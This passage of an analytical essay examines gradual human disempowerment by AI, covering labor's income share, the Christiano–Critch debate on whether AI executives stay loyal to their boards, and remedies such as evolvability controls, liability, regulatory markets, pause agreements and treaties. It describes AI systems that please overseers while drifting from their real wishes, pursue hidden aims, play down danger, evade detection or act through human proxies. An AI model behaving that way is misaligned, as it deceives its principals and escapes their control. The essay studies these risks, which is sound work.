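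That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But citizens there have little say over who governs, so the two countries illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people if they exist before the money arrives.

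The United States is nowhere near the point where firms can do without workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Employees' share of income is falling, but that doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the share has drifted down since about 1970. The figure also includes the pay of top executives and leaves out the self-employed. Employees aren't necessarily getting poorer, since a smaller share of a bigger economy can still be a larger amount.

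Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could affect growth and the distribution of power, makes the main objection to the premise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might keep those wages close to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson therefore expects people to keep economic power, though only a small number of them will hold it.

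A hypothetical town illustrates the difference. Its 100 households together earn $10 million a year. Half is wages, which all households share equally, and the other half goes to the 10 households that own the businesses. AI then triples the town's income but reduces wages to 5% of the total.

| | Income of a household without a business | Share of town income going to the 90 such households |
|---|---|---|
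| Before AI | $50,000 | 45% |
| After AI, no tax | $15,000 | 4.5% |
| After AI, with a 30% tax on business income that all households share | $100,500 | 30% |

People still own everything in the town, so people as a whole have lost nothing. With the tax, every household is richer than before. But the households without a business now get 85% of their income from the tax and depend on a government that no longer needs their work. They also have a smaller share of spending, so their wishes have less influence on what the market produces. Someone who lives on a government payment has nothing to fall back on if it stops, whereas someone with a job who loses their savings can earn more.

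*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes discourage people from working partly because people value leisure, which AI systems may not. These are good reasons to think that governments could share the gains, but it is less clear that they would. Today people can also put pressure on a government in other ways. For example, workers can strike, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI did all of these jobs, voting would have to work without that pressure.

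Davidson accepts one of Kulveit's points about culture, that to last, cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI did the work. But he expects people with money to keep shaping culture through what they choose to watch and read, and to copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replies that this treats people's tastes as fixed, although culture largely forms them. He points out that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already influence what some of the world's richest people believe.

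### Christiano's objection

Christiano raised the most important objection to the fourth premise in his 2021 reply to Critch's essay. He asked where any single company would go wrong and act against its shareholders. An AI system that runs a company and is loyal to its shareholders can automate as fully as its rivals, trade with the same suppliers and reinvest as much of the company's earnings. This is the idea behind strategy stealing, that people can match whatever makes a competitor grow and decide later how to use the proceeds.

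Christiano pointed out that the machines in the Production Web story manage to secure electricity and factories. He argued that loyal machines would work just as hard to secure food and oxygen if those were running out, and that a loyal AI executive would tell the board what was happening and ask for help in stopping it. He concluded that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the AI systems are disloyal to the people they work for.

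Critch replied by describing how a loyal AI executive could become less loyal through small losses of control, each approved by its board. At first the executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals are holding fewer of them, so the board tells the executive to go ahead without asking. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. All the boards would prefer that everyone slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder.

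Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when an AI executive keeps its board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. An AI system that takes care of its owners only when they can check on it was never loyal to them.

Critch and Davidson disagree partly about what "alignment" means, since Critch treats it as a matter of degree. But they also disagree about how hard it is for owners to make sure that an AI system is acting for them. Loyalty itself needn't slow a company down. As Davidson points out, an owner could compete by letting an AI system make as much money as possible without oversight. But checking that the system is loyal takes time. Competition therefore pushes owners to give up checking more than loyalty, and owners who stop checking won't know whether their system is loyal.

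Suppose an AI system offers to build a successor that will beat every rival but has only a 90% chance of being loyal. The owner may go bankrupt by refusing and will probably be fine after accepting. But after ten such upgrades, the chance that every successor was loyal is only about 35%. Christiano's objection succeeds if owners can easily confirm loyalty. If they can't, a company can be fully automated and competitive for years before its shareholders discover that it isn't working for them.

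Loyalty to a company's share price can also conflict with loyalty to its shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting a river that its shareholders drink from, or by destroying another company in which they own stock. Christiano assumes in his question that the AI system cares about shareholders as people, whereas executives today mostly have instructions to care about the shares.

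### Whether those in charge would let it happen

Governments could step in where shareholders fail. Carl Shulman, who had defended a similar view about saving and growth, argued in 2021 that a few powers could make a deal to accept slower growth. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together accounted for more than two-fifths of the world economy, so they could slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else. They had also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers didn't lie about an approaching disaster, their leaders would have every reason to prevent it.

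Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Neither figure comes from data, but they show that he considered competition a major concern.

Davidson applies Shulman's reasoning to *Gradual Disempowerment*. A few countries and AI companies matter most, and a few dozen people control them. Davidson asks how these people would lose their power if truthful AI advisers warned them it was about to happen. Everyone losing power despite aligned AI seems to him about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

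Kulveit answered that this overestimates how much leaders control today. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and an AI system built for a government department would serve the department. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Kings once decided what its predecessors collected, and they spent the money themselves. The authority is still named for the king, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent.

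A critic replied that British kings did not drift out of power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The example still supports Kulveit on the outcome, since an office can keep its title long after it has lost its power. But the kings saw what was happening and fought back, which supports the critic's account of the process. The example therefore doesn't explain why powerful people would fail to resist the quiet drift that is predicted.

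Davidson describes a scenario meant to state the opposing case as strongly as possible. In it, about 20 leading AI companies, spread across several groups of countries, compete. The most profitable AI systems spend part of their effort on worthless aims of their own. Their users come to believe that this is fine, that AI deserves its own projects, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. They buy AI systems that play down the danger and dismiss people who warn about it. Cautious investors keep some wealth, but they own less of the economy each year. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It resembles the selection for flattery in chatbots.

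Even people with honest, loyal advisers might fail to cooperate. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes an arms race between several small states, each with an AI diplomat more capable than any person. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead compete to make threats they can't take back, or a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trap. The author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, and thinks the argument depends on the answer.

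Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out how people would react. In its account, each change reinforces the next, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have reacted to new technology according to what they believed about it, and their reactions have changed the outcome. A bank can fail because customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, bans, new political movements or open conflict well before the technology arrives.

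This is a fair criticism of any forecast that moves steadily in one direction, but opposition can fail. In version 1c of the Production Web, people demand a shutdown, but governments find they can't carry one out without a civil war. Some reactions to technology also speed up the race, as when states race faster because they fear a rival's AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* adds that governments tend to respond slowly to labor market changes, especially when companies present them as successful innovation.

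### Whether people could take control back

People can hand over decisions without losing control. Someone who hires a lawyer or takes a taxi has delegated a task but can still change their mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way to get it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's control, because such systems might be more competent and less selfish than the people they replaced.

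The slow pace of the process is a reason for hope. People would have years to study a gradual loss of control and respond to it with the help of powerful AI, whereas a sudden takeover might be over before anyone understood it. Davidson adds that the process requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time, which may not be stable. AI systems aligned enough to help with alignment research should improve one another until the problem is gone, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage that research would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover rather than a gradual one.

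But a slow process can also remove the means of reversing it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that companies may use AI to close off the entry-level jobs in which people learn a profession. If careers last 40 years and a profession stops training beginners, half of its members will retire within 20 years. In Lo and Zhao's model, reliable AI similarly weakens selection for the ability to manage without it.

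Some automated businesses might have no owner for a government to give orders to. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program that takes payment in digital currency, keeps a small cut and uses it to pay anyone who will supply computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the program would keep running unless the government also stopped drivers and passengers from using it.

In most firms the obstacle would be more ordinary. A bakery chain whose employees can still order flour themselves could switch off its purchasing agent tomorrow and lose a little money. If nobody there has ordered flour for 20 years and its suppliers deal only with other agents, the chain has the same right to switch the agent off, but it would have no bread to sell the next morning.

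## Ways to change what competition rewards

A bakery chain could keep a few employees practiced at ordering flour so it can still switch off its AI purchasing agent. But if that raised costs and no rival did the same, the owners might replace the manager who insisted on it, and the next manager would face the same prices and rivals. Most proposed remedies therefore try to change what makes firms and AI systems grow, rather than correct them one at a time.

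### When correcting one firm is enough

In the city with three types of bakery, the fast-growing type has smoky ovens. Suppose inspectors close half of the fast bakeries. The survivors still grow by 20% a year while the slow, clean bakeries don't grow, so the ratio between the two types returns to its old level in less than four years. A yearly charge that cancels the advantage of smoky ovens would keep working.

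The same problem limits what one AI company can achieve by pausing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

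Correcting one firm can work if no other firm is ready to take its place, or if other firms copy the correction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on other firms copying Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

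This is plausible, because AI companies compete for scarce researchers as well as customers. But the evidence is one executive's experience, and the pressure probably works best for practices that cost little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster.

### Controlling how AI systems are copied

Selection needs variants that pass on their traits, so people could weaken it by limiting how AI systems copy and change themselves. Müller and colleagues want these limits in place before any AI system spreads on its own. They compare this to the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how animal viruses could reach people and governments could have made those routes safer. They also cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty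 is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

They go further than the declaration and argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule gives little guidance if the remedy also has a terrible worst case, such as an enforcement agency that nobody can restrain.

Rana and Singh try to make the controls practical with an "evolvability risk assessment". It covers five properties:

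- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything rewrites or recombines them
- whether rewards, customers or the need to avoid detection favor some variants
- whether the system can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account

Developers of high-impact systems would record the lineage of each variant and sign the variant so that they could revoke it later. They could not release a system that acquires its own cloud computing or deploys itself unsupervised, and any system they did release would have to pass shutdown tests planned in advance.

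The arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built had the first four properties, but its agents could do little except submit an answer. A company that automatically copies and edits its best sales agents would have all five. The checklist would cover much ordinary business, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property makes a system dangerous. Signatures also won't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes the check.

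Biologists have restricted the reproduction of organisms they engineer. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed to carry out some genetic engineering only in weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. Research continued, and no known epidemic resulted. But many biologists later decided that the danger had been smaller than they feared, so the rules may not deserve much of the credit. AI agents could also be harder to contain than bacteria, because they can search for security holes.

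### Making harm unprofitable

Another approach changes which variants succeed without changing how they are copied. In the example of the lake with a thousand fish farms, each farmer saves $299 a month by going without a filter. A charge of $300 a month on every farm without one would make every farmer install a filter without having to trust the others.

The United States did something similar with sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A 1990 law required power plants, starting in 1995, to have a permit for each ton they released, and let them trade the permits. By 2010 their emissions were about two-thirds lower than in 1990, although cheaper low-sulfur coal and other regulations also helped.

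Instruments in the chimneys measured the sulfur, but no instrument measures how much an AI agent misleads its users or how much control people lose when a company automates. Taxing something easier to measure could backfire. When the arithmetic market charged agents for each token they wrote, it filled up with agents that gave wrong answers.

Legal liability avoids part of this problem, because a court assesses the damage after it happens. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million. If the risky step would earn them $200 million, liability won't deter them. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay $1 trillion either. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that AI companies should remain liable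 even if they comply with safety laws, and that liability isn't enough on its own.

### Who pays the inspectors

Strong penalties can favor AI systems that merely look compliant, so much depends on the inspectors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors do inside banks, with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

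An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient with it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as meeting the pollution limit when it didn't, and the plants cut their pollution.

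Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, but they would lose their licenses if they couldn't demonstrate the required results. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives an example of such a result from banking, a minimum level of consumer access to credit. Clark and Hadfield hope private regulators would keep up with AI better than officials who write detailed rules.

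Companies would still prefer a lenient regulator, so competition could select for leniency wherever the government can't see the results. The European Union has long let makers of medical devices choose and pay the government-authorized private body that certifies them. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the French company PIP for years before French inspectors discovered in 2010 that PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

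The regulators that Clark and Hadfield propose would have to prove results, which is stricter than approving a company's procedures. But judging regulators by results works poorly for rare disasters. If an AI system fails catastrophically once in 20 years on average, a careless regulator has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

A regulator paid only for catching violations would have no income if every company behaved well. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of regulators, instead recommends that governments pay regulators by default and withhold payment from those that miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. It leaves open whether new regulators could stay in business without AI companies buying them.

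### Keeping ownership with people

A market gives more weight to the wishes of people who own more, so spreading ownership would change what it produces. Ojha's discussion of Amodei's policy ideas in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* mentions "universal capital accounts", which would give everyone some investments.

In the hypothetical town of 100 households, equal shares in 30% of the businesses would give a household without a business of its own $100,500 a year, the same amount it would receive from a 30% tax on business income. But a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate property. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half.

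People can also lose property by selling it. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and a small group later controlled much of the country's industry, partly through separate deals with the government. Accounts that people can't sell would prevent this, but the accounts' share of the economy could still shrink. If the town's households spend everything their 30% earns while the other owners' holdings grow by 5% a year, the households own less than 4% after 50 years. They are no poorer, but they have little influence over what businesses do.

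A related proposal would bar AI systems from owning property. Every account would belong to a person or to a company answerable to people, and an AI lineage could not accumulate wealth for itself. England tried a comparable rule in 1279, when Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church, which never died and so rarely gave land up. Donors got around the law by giving land to people who held it for the Church's benefit, until Parliament closed that route in 1391. An AI system could likewise work through a person who signs whatever it prepares. The ban would still give courts someone to hold responsible, but it wouldn't ensure that this person made the decisions.

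### Agreements among rivals

Competitors could also agree not to compete in certain ways. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which AI labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

US antitrust law may forbid this, because an agreement among competitors to produce less is usually illegal whatever its purpose. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

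| Form of the pause | What holds the labs to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| Each lab has a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's decision to trigger a pause | Medium |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement | Their commitments to one another | High |

Notification, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defense, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument when engineers claimed that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every lab to stop at a certain threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He doesn't want a general exemption, which could shield ordinary price-fixing.

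### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that automate AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers.

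Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and the four biggest labs had endorsed one within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On September 29, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent audits, with a ten-person oversight board planned (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). But by December 2 there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A company loses nothing by endorsing a limit on all companies until the limit takes effect.

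Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed five elements for a federal law. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a model's release or even its internal use. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model much more capable than earlier ones to help develop the next. The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

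Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The gap suggests that a company thinks it can hold back only a little on its own. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, rivals' systems would improve by about 8% on this measure while a company stood still for 14 days, and by about 67% over 90 days. Anthropic loses less ground than this during its wait, since its engineers can go on working with older models.

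David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $40 million. Competition would then favor larger companies, whether or not the rules improved safety.

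Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but they would have to set a threshold. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, set it at 10²⁵ computing operations for training a model. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks predicts that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is probably right about a fixed threshold, since computing keeps getting cheaper. A threshold that rises with the most advanced models would avoid this problem, though some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

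People who want stricter rules made nearly the opposite complaint about the October draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put Anthropic's business interests first and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, so the evaluators would have the same reason to please their clients that Gujarat's auditors had.

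Both complaints could be right, because a law can burden small companies with paperwork while barely restraining large ones. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November proposals are stricter in some respects. For example, they would leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas the draft would have overridden some state laws. This counts against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture.

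One test of a proposed law is how it would affect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that regulation can change what markets reward but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every company could improve its models by only the same percentage each year, the leader would stay ahead, whereas a common ceiling would let the others catch up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a ceiling on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people until labs prove their safeguards. Amodei doesn't specify in his outline which kind of limit he wants.

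Congress may take up the question in January, when Democrats gain control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation that passes.

### Whether a remedy survives competition between states

A country that taxes or slows its AI companies may fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason. He would combine domestic limits with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a ban on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection against the theft of models. This approach leaves time for domestic limits only while the United States stays ahead. If it were 12 months ahead and its own rules slowed it by 3 months a year, the lead would be gone after four years. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

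The alternative is a treaty that penalizes countries for staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is recovering. But industry had found substitutes, and no country weakened its military by giving the chemicals up.

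AI gives states more reason to cheat. Inspectors could find the largest data centers, which need enormous amounts of electricity, but they would have more trouble telling what the computers inside were doing. They would also have to inspect more sites as developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power.

### A single world authority

Bostrom's remedy for selection among values is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democracy or a dictatorship. It would end competition between states, though firms and people could still compete under its rules. The singleton would prevent any competitor from becoming strong enough to escape those rules, and it could tax ways of life that spread at everyone else's expense.

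No such world authority has ever existed, but large empires suggest its strengths and weaknesses. After 1433 the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages, and China had no rival court that could send the ships instead. Columbus, by contrast, could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. A world authority could stop a dangerous AI project as completely as the Ming court stopped the voyages, but it could also persist in a mistake for just as long.

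The danger also grows with time. If an authority has a 1% chance each year of coming under the control of someone who abuses it, the chance over a century is about 63%. When states compete, people can flee a tyrant and other governments can resist one, but a world authority with AI soldiers and officials might leave no one able to do either.

A body with narrower powers would be safer. Governments could create an agency with the right to inspect large data centers and stop training runs, but with no AI systems or army of its own, and let courts overrule it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has similarly limited powers. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, and other governments didn't prevent it from testing a bomb almost four years later, in 2006. If breaking an AI agreement could cause irreversible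 harm within weeks, an agency that relied on its members for enforcement would probably act too late.
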